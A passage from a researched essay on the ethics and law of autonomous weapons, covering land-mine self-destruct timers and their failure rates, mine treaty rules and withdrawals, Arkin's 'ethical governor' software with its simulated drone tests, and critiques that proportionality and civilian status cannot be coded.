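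Outside advisers gave DARPA more measured support. A Defense Science Board task force, in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), called the agency "absolutely right" to organise its research around the three projects. But its members could not agree whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat, or how soon any of the applications would be ready.

The task force also noted that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death application would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. It warned that obtaining the rules might cost more than everything else combined, because somebody first had to understand the human behaviour that the machine was meant to imitate. Coding a prohibition requires the same work, since somebody has to work out how a good sentry recognises a surrender before a programmer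 can write it down.

Two members were openly sceptical, though neither tried to stop the programme. Frederick Brooks, who had led development of the software for IBM's System/360 computers, thought DARPA was favouring glamorous projects over feasible ones. Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers.

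### Who answers for a wrong attack?

In 1987 Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, addressed autonomous weapons and the laws of war. He also wrote a chapter on new high-technology weapons for the essay collection *Computers in Battle*, which included Jacky's history of the Strategic Computing Program.

The laws of war are addressed to people. They limit whom soldiers and commanders may attack, and a court can punish those who disobey. A soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order. A coded prohibition might also stop a weapon from carrying out such an order, but only if its programmers had foreseen that kind of order and nobody had changed the code since. If the weapon attacks civilians anyway, a court cannot usefully punish it and has to identify a person whose decision led to the attack.

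In *Computing, research, and war*, Beusmans and Wieckert (1989) argued that computer professionals like themselves exercise power, because they use specialised knowledge to build things for society, and that this power brings responsibilities. They taught an undergraduate course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987. One student had not realised how much computing mattered to the armed forces, and now had to think about what work to accept.

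An autonomous weapon spreads responsibility over at least three people. Suppose a robot sent to attack tanks in a valley destroys a school bus. The commander chose the valley, perhaps without checking whether the school was open. The operator may have entered the wrong boundary or ignored a fault light. The designer may have written a target signature that a bus could match. If each of them did one of these things, all three share the blame.

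Responsibility is harder to trace when all three acted reasonably. The commander may have relied on the test results, the operator followed the manual, and the designer met a specification that somebody else had approved. A built-in constraint can make this case more common, because it gives the commander a reason to think the weapon will handle the problem. It can also make responsibility easier to trace if the designers state exactly what the constraint does and does not prevent. For example, a commander who knows the robot cannot distinguish a bus from a tank has no excuse for sending it to a valley with a school.

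### Better safeguards or no such weapon

CPSR's members disagreed about how to object to military computing. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that some of the members' discussions, often led by Suchman, were about whether to call it wrong or only to argue that it would not work. In public they relied mainly on their technical expertise, arguing that the missile-defence and Strategic Computing systems were likely to contain software errors and that the government should therefore not develop them.

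If the only thing wrong with an autonomous tank is that it mistakes buses for tanks, fixing that error answers the objection. But a lower error rate will not satisfy someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill a person. The technical argument was easier to defend to generals and senators, but it committed CPSR to accepting a weapon that passed the tests, unless the group was also willing to make the moral argument.

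Parnas rejected missile defence outright on technical grounds, because he thought nobody could test its safeguards well enough to trust them. For a weapon that engineers could test realistically, his argument would support more testing instead. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to giving computers decisions with potentially devastating consequences, which leaves room for computers in many other military jobs. Beusmans and Wieckert thought some of their colleagues were justified in refusing military money, but did not call for computer science to cut all ties with the military. Jacky opposed any use of artificial intelligence in weapons.

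DARPA cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle in April 1988, before anyone had to choose between these positions. The agency had spent more than $13 million on the first phase. The ethical objections do not seem to have influenced the decision. The army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

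## Self-destruct rules for land mines and cluster munitions

While American computer scientists argued over whether anyone could test a limit coded into a weapon, American forces already had a simple limit built into their scatterable land mines. Aircraft dropped or artillery fired these autonomous weapons in large numbers, and each mine carried a clock to blow it up after a preset time. A clock needs no information about people or vehicles, so it is one of the easier limits to test. Governments could also write it into treaties, and in 1996 they set maximum failure rates for it.

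### A timer in place of a map or a fence

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980), or Protocol II of the CCW, allowed armed forces to scatter mines from a distance only over an area that was a military objective or contained one. They also had to record accurately where the mines lay or fit each mine with an "effective neutralizing mechanism". The mechanism could be automatic or remotely controlled, and it had to end the danger once the mine no longer served its military purpose.

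The protocol set no time limit or maximum failure rate, so a mine that stayed live for five years could comply if its owner expected to need it that long. An army that accurately mapped its mines did not have to fit them with any disabling mechanism.

States rewrote the protocol in 1996. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) requires forces to record where they scatter mines, and it also requires a timer in every scattered anti-personnel mine, meaning one designed mainly to be set off by a person. A technical annex specifies how well the timer must work:

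- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard, unless they are in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor and later clear. A timer can therefore replace a fence, although it shortens the period in which civilians can be hurt rather than keeping them out while the mines are live. The amended protocol still forbids indiscriminate use and requires advance warning to civilians, but forces may skip the warning if circumstances do not permit it.

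The negotiators also planned for timers that fail. Anti-personnel mines must produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron, and a device that explodes when someone tampers with a mine must not keep working after the mine has stopped working.

The rules are much looser for anti-vehicle mines. Scattered ones need a timer and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no percentages for them. States could also defer the timer rules for old stocks until nine years after the protocol took effect. It took effect on 3 December 1998, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, so the last deferrals ran out in December 2007. The protocol has 106 parties.

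### What the percentages allow

If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines and all of them activate, the rules allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable 99 per cent of the mines whose timers failed. A battery suits this purpose because it runs down even if everything else in the mine is broken.

The other 990 mines may stay on the ground with their explosive inside. The annex counts only mines that still "function as a mine" and leaves out those that never activated. Like Hague Convention VIII, it sets a standard for how manufacturers design and build mines, so it does not oblige anyone to count failures after a war.

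Failures matter most when the timer is short. If 10,000 mines have four-hour timers and all of them work, the mines are live for a combined total of about 1,670 days. If 1,000 of the timers fail and those mines stay live until their batteries die at 120 days, they add about 120,000 days, or 72 times that total. If only one timer in 10,000 fails, it adds 120 days. The case for short timers depends heavily on the true failure rate.

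### What the clearance teams found in Kuwait

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a review of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War, quotes the US Army's description of how a scatterable mine works:

1. At launch, the mine receives a physical signal, such as spin or acceleration, and an electronic signal that also starts the self-destruct clock.
2. A short delay gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or other dispenser time to get away.
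3. The mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5 per cent fail this test and blow up at once.
4. The mine stays live until something triggers it or the clock runs out. The usual settings are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days, but mines explode at anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent of the set time. A four-hour mine may therefore explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

If the mine does not explode, its battery should die within 120 days. The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent. Its mine programme office had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years and reported that none was still live afterwards. If the tests were independent, that result gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 22,000 mines would stay live under those conditions. Parnas had argued that nobody could produce evidence of this kind for missile defence.

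American forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, which Small Arms Review divides into 27,967 anti-personnel and 89,667 anti-vehicle mines. Nearly all were Gators, a type that aircraft scatter from cluster bombs. At the Pentagon's failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. But Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

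The Department of Defense called this data questionable and said the contractor had misidentified ordnance. The contractor reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired mine, although American forces had fired only 432. This is a good objection, and GAO could not resolve the discrepancy. But even without the artillery mines, the contractor counted 1,046 Gator duds, almost 90 times the number of failures that the Pentagon's rate implied for the whole war.

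GAO had other reasons to take the count seriously. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought its records thorough and accurate. The Pentagon had also used the same data in a study of the cost of putting self-destruct fuzes in other munitions.

The finds do not show that the mines would have broken the treaty's 10 per cent limit, which did not yet exist in 1991. The 1,046 Gators were 0.9 per cent of those used. If the other six sectors had each contained as many, which nobody knows, the share would have been 6.3 per cent. (Some of the failed mines may have exploded or sunk into the sand before anyone counted them.)

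The one-in-1,000 limit is harder to judge. The Gators found in this one sector were about nine in every 1,000 used, but the contractor's staff treated them as dangerous without establishing whether they still worked as mines. Some staff thought they had seen Gators explode without being touched, perhaps because of the desert heat, more than a year after the war. Such a mine could still kill someone, but if its battery was dead, it would arguably no longer "function as a mine" under the annex.

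The army's own documents also contradict the 99.99 per cent figure. According to its 1998 field manual, 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the failure rate implied by the official figure. A July 2000 army study put the dud rate of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine at over 7 per cent with a short timer and over 10 per cent with a long one.

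The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. In tests of the Volcano mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but GAO lists only one of them as a hazardous dud and says 24 had never armed. The programme office could exclude those 24 because they were not live, though a farmer who found one would have no way to know that.

The ground also affects reliability. Army manuals reported more failures on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces, and between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. The Pentagon said it had used the same self-destruct design in all its mines since 1970, so they may share weaknesses.

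A working timer also protects a force's own soldiers only if they know where the mines are and when the timers will run out. According to an army report, the air force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later found themselves driving through the minefields. GAO found that the services attributed no American casualties to American mines, though unidentified mines or ordnance had caused 142 casualties. Some commanders were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass.

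### Why the cluster convention exempts some munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and releases submunitions, many of which explode on impact and have no timer to destroy them if they fail. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), American submunitions killed at least 25 American military personnel in the Gulf War. The contractor in Kuwait found almost 118,000 unexploded submunitions in its sector.

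The Pentagon had expected 2 to 4 per cent of submunitions to fail, but one of its documents put the rate for the M77 at 10 to 20 per cent. A single rocket carried 644 M77s, so it could leave between 64 and 129 duds.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans these weapons, but it exempts a munition that meets all of the following conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
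- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Under the convention, the conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. A submunition that fires at one object does not blast everything beneath it. The limit on numbers reduces the duds left behind, since nine submunitions with a 10 per cent failure rate leave fewer than one dud on average. The weight condition excludes the small bomblets that children are most likely to pick up.

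The convention sets no maximum failure rate, so a manufacturer cannot qualify for the exemption through good test results alone. That seems wise after Kuwait, but it also means that a submunition with an unreliable timer may qualify.

The exemption permits some small autonomous weapons, even though the convention bans simpler ones. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, is usually considered exempt because it releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles. The convention doesn't require the "target object" to be military. Sharkey's objection to the BLU-108, that its warheads could attack a hot bus as readily as a tank, would also apply to a munition that met all five conditions.

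### The dispute over anti-personnel mines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, often called the Ottawa treaty, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. The ban depends on whether the victim sets off the weapon, so a self-destruct timer doesn't exempt a mine, but a soldier may still fire a similar charge by command at people he can see.

| Treaty | What a timer allows | Permitted failures |
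|---|---|---|
| Protocol II, 1980 | Scattering mines without an accurate record of their location | No figure |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Laying anti-personnel mines by hand without a guarded fence | 10 per cent after 30 days, 0.1 per cent after 120 |
| Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | An exemption, if the munition meets the other four conditions | No figure |

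The United States has been the most prominent defender of timers. It joined the amended protocol but not the Ottawa treaty. The argument for allowing mines with timers runs roughly as follows:

1. Mines do much of their harm to civilians after they have stopped being useful to the army that laid them.
2. A timer with a backup battery prevents nearly all of that harm.
3. While it is live, a mine endangers civilians much as other weapons do, and the ordinary rules on attacks can deal with this.
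4. So the law should require timers but let armies keep the mines.

The second premise has impressive arithmetic behind it, since a mine that is live for four hours has about one 22,000th as much time to kill someone as one that is live for ten years. Mines are also useful to armies. American doctrine valued them for protecting troops, slowing attacks and reducing the number of soldiers needed to hold ground.

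Supporters of a ban can answer that the third premise leaves out how the mine selects its victims. An artillery crew decides where a shell will land and fires it about a minute beforehand. An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or pulls a wire, even if that person is a child. In the earlier calculation of false triggers, this mine's error rate would be close to 100 per cent. A timer only shortens the time the mine is active, so it doesn't protect a child who walks on the second day through a minefield set to self-destruct after 15 days.

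Self-destruction can also be dangerous. Mines set for 15 days may explode at any time from day 12, and villagers who do not know the setting cannot tell when to stay away.

The Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the increase in casualties to newly laid mines, particularly in Myanmar, and to refugees returning to contaminated land in Syria. Reliable timers could have spared many of the Syrians hurt by old mines, but they would have helped less in Myanmar, where new mines were hurting people.

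Timers are easiest to justify where a commander can keep civilians away for as long as the mines are live. That may be manageable for four hours in an empty desert, but fifteen days beside a village road would require guards or a fence, and the protocol lets armies use a timer instead of either. A ban rules out the desert minefield too, but it means no officer has to predict who will walk past.

The ban has also led countries to destroy their stockpiles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 157 of the Ottawa treaty's 162 parties report having no stockpiles, and 94 countries have finished destroying a total of more than 55 million mines. This is good evidence that the treaty changed its members' peacetime behavior, though most of them did not expect to be invaded.

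### Withdrawals since 2025

Five countries near Russia have left the Ottawa treaty, the first to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates on which they submitted their withdrawals, which took effect six months later:

| Country | Submitted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
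| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to withdraw from it.

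All five are still parties to the amended Protocol II. Poland may therefore lay mines without timers along the border, but only if soldiers fence and monitor the minefield and clear it before they leave. Poland is buying the mines in case of an enemy advance, and such an advance would excuse the soldiers from these duties if it forced them out of the area or made compliance impossible.

The Ottawa treaty does not allow a country to withdraw during a war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would instead "suspend" the treaty while it fought Russia, which had used anti-personnel mines extensively. Ukraine had already received anti-personnel mines from the United States in November and December 2024. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including types that drones drop. On a plain reading of the amended protocol,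 a drone is an aircraft, so every anti-personnel mine it drops needs a timer and a backup.

### American policy and the Gators in Iran

American policy has changed several times, but for much of this century it has treated long-lived mines as the main problem. In 2004 President George W. Bush's administration promised to stop using mines without timers after 2010. President Obama went further in 2014 and ruled out all anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted that restriction in January 2020 for mines that self-destruct within 30 days, and President Biden restored it in June 2022.

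The second Trump administration reversed the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a memo signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth provides for case-by-case limits on mine use and for steps to minimise civilian harm. Much more therefore depends on the judgement of whoever approves each use.

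American forces may have scattered Gator mines again in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of anti-vehicle mines near villages. CBS News could not independently verify the images, and US Central Command would not comment. The evidence that the mines are American is fairly strong, because the United States is the only party to the war known to own this system.

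A Gator dispenser can release both anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, up to 94 in all, over an area nearly half a mile wide. According to Common Dreams, an expert at the intelligence company Janes told the investigators that the photographs showed no anti-personnel mines, but that people might not have found them yet. If there were none, the Ottawa treaty would not have prohibited the attack even if the United States had joined the treaty.

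The anti-vehicle mine explodes when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field. It cannot distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry full of vegetables, and it sometimes explodes when civilians try to move it. The timer would eventually destroy most of the mines, but until then the villagers would need to know that the mines were there and how long to stay away.

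## The ethical governor: laws of war written as software

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began a project for the US Army Research Office that was far more ambitious than a mine's self-destruct timer, which enforces a single limit. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) calls the result an artificial "conscience", software that keeps an armed robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Arkin received $300,000 over three years to survey opinion, design the software and build a prototype, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

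The main component is the ethical governor, named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and it can change or block the attack. Arkin set out the design in a 2007 report. In its conclusion, quoted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

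### What soldiers in Iraq told the army

The conduct of human soldiers motivated Arkin. In 2006 an army medical team surveyed more than 1,700 soldiers and marines in Iraq. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

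Arkin thought a robot could do better, partly because it feels no anger. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier might shoot first.

The survey is good evidence that many troops held attitudes at odds with the law. It does not show how often they attacked the wrong people, so it gives no human error rate to compare with a robot's. Some of the misconduct, such as torture or silence about a comrade's crime, also has little to do with the decision to fire, which is all the governor controls.

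### How an attack gets permission

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the prototype. A proposed attack goes through these steps:

1. Perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, written λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.
2. The controller that runs the robot's ordinary behaviour proposes a lethal response, ρ.
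3. An evidence generator turns the sensor data, the proposed response and the mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "target within kill zone".
4. The governor retrieves the active constraints. It keeps those from the laws of war in a long-term memory and those from the mission's rules of engagement in a short-term one.
5. A logic program tests the prohibitions against the statements, and then the obligations.
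6. If the attack passes, the software searches for a weapon and an aiming point that limit civilian harm.
7. If the attack fails at any point, the governor blocks it and reports which constraint was responsible.

In Arkin's notation, the aim is that ρ ∉ P_l-unethical, where P_l-unethical is the set of all unethical lethal responses. Nobody can list that whole set, so the governor tests two sets of constraints instead, C_Forbidden and C_Obligate. Written out with his symbols, an attack in situation Sᵢ passes if

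[∀c ∈ C_Forbidden: ¬c(Sᵢ)] ∧ [∃c ∈ C_Obligate: c(Sᵢ)]

Here c(Sᵢ) means that the condition in constraint c holds in that situation. In words, no prohibition may apply, and at least one obligation must apply. The prohibitions are absolute, so a large military gain cannot outweigh one, whereas it could have in a battle management system that added everything into a single score.

The second half of the test makes holding fire the default. A soldier is often allowed to shoot at an enemy even when not required to, but the robot may shoot only if its orders require it.

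A programmer's omissions affect the two halves differently. If nobody writes an obligation, the second half is never true, so the robot never fires and the army misses a target. If nobody writes a prohibition against attacking ambulances, the first half does not block an attack on one, and a patient may die. A broad obligation also removes much of the second half's protection. One obligation in the prototype was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which covers any convoy the software labels as hostile.

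### A funeral in the kill zone

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation program. A simulated drone flew a fixed route with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The researchers set its controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The test runs as follows:

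1. The evidence generator produces four true statements: the drone has identified the target, the target is in the kill zone, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a group of soldiers.
2. One prohibition forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries. The soldiers are inside them, so it does not apply.
3. Another prohibition protects cultural property. Its logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". Both parts are true, so it applies.
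4. A single violation is enough. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, and the drone resumes its mission.

American officers had faced this choice in Afghanistan in July 2006, when a drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral. They decided under their own rules not to attack, and the governor reproduced that decision.

The hardest part was identifying the people as enemy soldiers and the place as a cemetery, and the simulation supplied both facts to the governor. Arkin and colleagues call accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research" and say that the methods for weighing evidence were "yet to be determined". A real funeral would also have brought relatives, perhaps with children. If the map had left out the cemetery, the third statement would have been missing and the prohibition would not have applied.

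The coded rule also differs from the law it represents. The law protects important cultural property, which may not include an ordinary cemetery, and property can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes. The governor forbids an attack on any identified target near a landmark, even a gun crew firing from behind the gravestones. This is a reasonable simplification if the aim is to spare civilians, but an enemy who learned of it could protect a gun by placing it near a landmark.

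### Choosing a bomb for a convoy

The other scenario places an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself and the rules oblige an attack, so the software moves on to proportionality. It searches in this order:

1. It selects the most effective weapon for the target.
2. It goes through the release positions that would destroy the target and discards any that would violate a prohibition, for example by damaging the hospital.
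3. For each remaining position it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, and keeps the position with the lowest total.
4. If that total is acceptable for a target of this importance, it approves the weapon and position.
5. If the total is too high, or no position is left, it tries the next weapon. If it runs out of weapons, the governor blocks the attack.

The experimenters made up the weapon data, some of which are below:

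| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius of civilian casualties | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2 per cent | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20 per cent | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90 per cent | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

They also made up the standard for how much collateral damage is acceptable. It rates a target's military necessity from 1 to 5. The software may cause no collateral damage at level 1, at most low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The convoy was at level 2.

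The software selected the GBU-12 and found a position that damaged neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. With the made-up numbers, though, a building 600 feet from the blast would count as undamaged even if its occupants were well inside the civilian casualty radius. The low casualty estimate therefore depends heavily on how the software counts people indoors.

The procedure also stops at the first acceptable weapon, which may not be the one that harms the fewest civilians. The drone carried four Hellfires. If effectiveness means the chance of destroying the convoy and each shot is independent, firing all four gives a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, chance and would probably spare a taxi more than 20 feet away. The bomb gives a 90 per cent chance. An officer might well choose the bomb, since a convoy that survives the first missile will scatter. But somebody should weigh that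 advantage against the lives in the taxi, and the procedure omits this step because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops once it finds an acceptable one.

### The operator's override

Each constraint has a switch that marks it as active or inactive and also records operator overrides. Changing the long-term memory, which holds the laws of war, requires two-key permission. The software considers an attack only while somebody has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a "responsibility advisor", which addresses that responsibility before the mission, and discusses the consequences of overrides.

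An operator's override is easy to defend when it stops an attack, because it can only add to the governor's restraint, but it is more troubling when it permits one. The operator may know that the shrine on the map collapsed years ago, or may be furious about a dead comrade, and the software cannot distinguish between these reasons. An override that permits an attack therefore gives the decision back to the soldiers whose conduct led Arkin to build the governor.

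A two-key rule helps if the second person judges independently. If two officers would each wrongly agree one time in ten, both would do so one time in a hundred. But two officers from the same unit, under the same attack, are unlikely to be that independent, and the army survey suggests that many troops would cover for each other.

### Canning's rule and a manned gun

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, offered a simpler rule in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006). Machines could attack weapons and other machines by themselves, but a human would decide on any attack aimed at people. He compared this to shooting the bow instead of the archer. He also wanted to equip the machines with non-lethal devices to persuade enemies to abandon their weapons before the machines destroyed those weapons.

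The rule of targeting equipment rather than people makes the engineering easier, because a gun has a more regular shape than an enemy combatant. Harpy already fits the rule because it attacks radars, but Arkin's simulated drone does not, since it could attack soldiers on foot.

The rule is hard to apply to a machine gun with a crew of two. If the drone fires a missile at the gun, it kills the crew without any human having decided to kill them. If it waits until they leave, they can keep firing in the meantime. If it asks an operator, it needs a working radio link. The non-lethal devices might drive the crew away, but soldiers with orders to hold a position may stay.

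Killing the gunners would usually be lawful, because they are combatants, so Canning could accept the first option. But then his rule would limit what the sensor looks for without keeping machines from killing people. A drone that recognised only the gun would also kill gunners who stood beside it with their hands up in surrender. The rule works much better for a weapon with nobody at it, such as another drone.

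### Can software recognise a civilian?

Sharkey wrote *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) with Lucy Suchman, a co-author of the 1984 critique of DARPA's plan. They repeat his argument that the law has no definition of a civilian that a computer could apply, and add that sensors may establish that something is a human, but little else. Fighters often wear no uniform, and British teenagers had defeated surveillance cameras just by wearing hooded jackets.

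Arkin's design addresses this with a threshold, τ, which is the minimum certainty the robot needs before it can attack someone. Suppose the threshold for "combatant" is 0.95. If the robot's certainty estimates are accurate, at most five in every 100 people it attacks will be noncombatants. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers that figure to one, but more enemy fighters will escape.

Sharkey and Suchman's objection applies to the condition about accuracy. An engineer can check the software's certainties against recordings from one valley, but in the next valley farmers may carry rifles to protect their sheep. As with the sentry robot and the nun, the software could then give a certainty of 99 per cent and be wrong most of the time. The threshold also doesn't help if the designers defined "combatant" badly.

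Sharkey and Suchman expected that within 50 years machines would achieve at most limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances. Their forecast now looks too pessimistic for vehicles, which drones can recognise, but it may still hold for people out of uniform.

Sharkey and Suchman also object to the names Arkin gave his software. A component called the ethical adaptor keeps a number, V_guilt, that rises when people report that the robot has broken the rules. Once V_guilt passes a set maximum, the robot stops using its weapons. They compare this to a thermostat that switches off the heat, and suggest that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. The mechanism could still be useful, because a robot that has made several mistakes probably should stop, but it acts only after someone has been hurt and a surviving witness has reported it.

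### Can software judge proportionality?

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. One of its main arguments is that proportionality requires human judgement, because no programmer can list beforehand every situation in which a commander may have to apply the rule. It also argues that machines cannot read intentions. It gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may understand what is happening, but a robot might detect only one person running towards it and two others with weapons.

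Sharkey and Suchman explain why the governor's search for a weapon is only a partial reply. They distinguish the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least harm to civilians from the hard one of deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin's software works on the easy problem, but for the hard one it depends on two human inputs, the target's necessity level and the table of acceptable damage. When it classed the possible deaths in the taxi as acceptable, it was applying a judgement the experimenters had made before the drone took off.

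That is a defensible way to use a computer as long as the human judgement stays valid. If the target loses its value during the flight, as a radar might once the air raid is over, the drone will still use the old necessity level unless someone sends it a new one.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sketch a weapon that would leave more of the hard problem to people. It would fire by itself in easy cases but wait for higher authorisation when it expected collateral damage above a certain level. This would probably have delayed the attack beside the taxi until an officer had considered it. But the design requires a good estimate of civilian harm. Anderson and colleagues, who oppose a ban, concede that weapons able to make such estimates or to assess civilian status did not exist in 2014.

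### A proof that no program can always choose rightly

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, raise an objection that would remain even with better sensors. They describe a situation in which a robot has all the information and one of two actions is clearly right, but no program can always work out which one.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm can solve it for every program:

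1. Suppose that an algorithm A could always give the correct answer.
2. Use A to write a new program, A′. When A′ receives the text of some program, it uses A to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, A′ runs forever. If the answer is no, A′ stops.
3. Give A′ its own text. If A′ stops, then A must have answered no, which is wrong. If A′ runs forever, then A must have answered yes, which is also wrong.
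4. So no such algorithm A can exist.

Englert and colleagues then imagine an engineer, possibly a saboteur, who installs new software for a railway switch. A robot guard can read all of the code. It must detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards workers on a closed track, and release her otherwise.

The robot cannot always judge the engineer correctly, because doing so would solve the halting problem. For any program B, the engineer could write switch software that runs B for as many steps as its input has symbols, and sends the train towards the workers only if B stops within that time. A long enough input would then cause a crash if B ever stops, and otherwise the software is harmless. The robot would therefore have to work out whether B ever stops, even though the switch software always finishes quickly.

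In the military version, terrorists have altered the autopilots of some road convoys. Drones land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the code. They must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. No program can guide the drones correctly in every case.

### A governor that refuses when unsure

The proof does not rule out a governor that holds fire whenever it lacks an answer. Suppose a drone spends up to an hour trying inputs on a copy of the autopilot. If an input causes a crash, the drone has found the malicious code and may attack. If the hour runs out, it holds fire. As long as the copy behaves like the real autopilot, this drone will never attack a harmless convoy, but it will miss some malicious ones, and people may die as a result.

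This is consistent with the theorem, because Englert and colleagues count an algorithm's failure to answer as a failure. They show that no program can make the right choice every time. A prohibition requires only that the weapon never make one particular wrong choice, and a weapon that never fired would meet that requirement. Undecidability therefore limits how useful a cautious governor can be, but does not prevent it from enforcing its prohibitions.

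Arkin's permission test also avoids the halting problem, because his prototype uses propositional logic for its constraints, which combines a fixed number of true-or-false statements. With 20 statements there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, and engineers could check the governor's response to every one. They could not check this way whether "target is a combatant" is true of the person in front of the camera, but that difficulty comes from the sensors and the definitions, not the halting problem.

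Englert and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare and contrived, and they make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. They would prefer that nobody develop these weapons. Failing that, they want manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This is possible despite the theorem, because checking an existing proof is far easier than finding one for arbitrary software.

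They also fear that governments will use the theorem as an excuse and call a war crime a "*provably* unavoidable exception". That excuse is much weaker if the machine can refuse to answer. A machine that has to choose may make some unavoidable errors, but a government that lets its weapon fire without an answer has decided which kind of error it prefers.

### Benchmarks and language models in 2025

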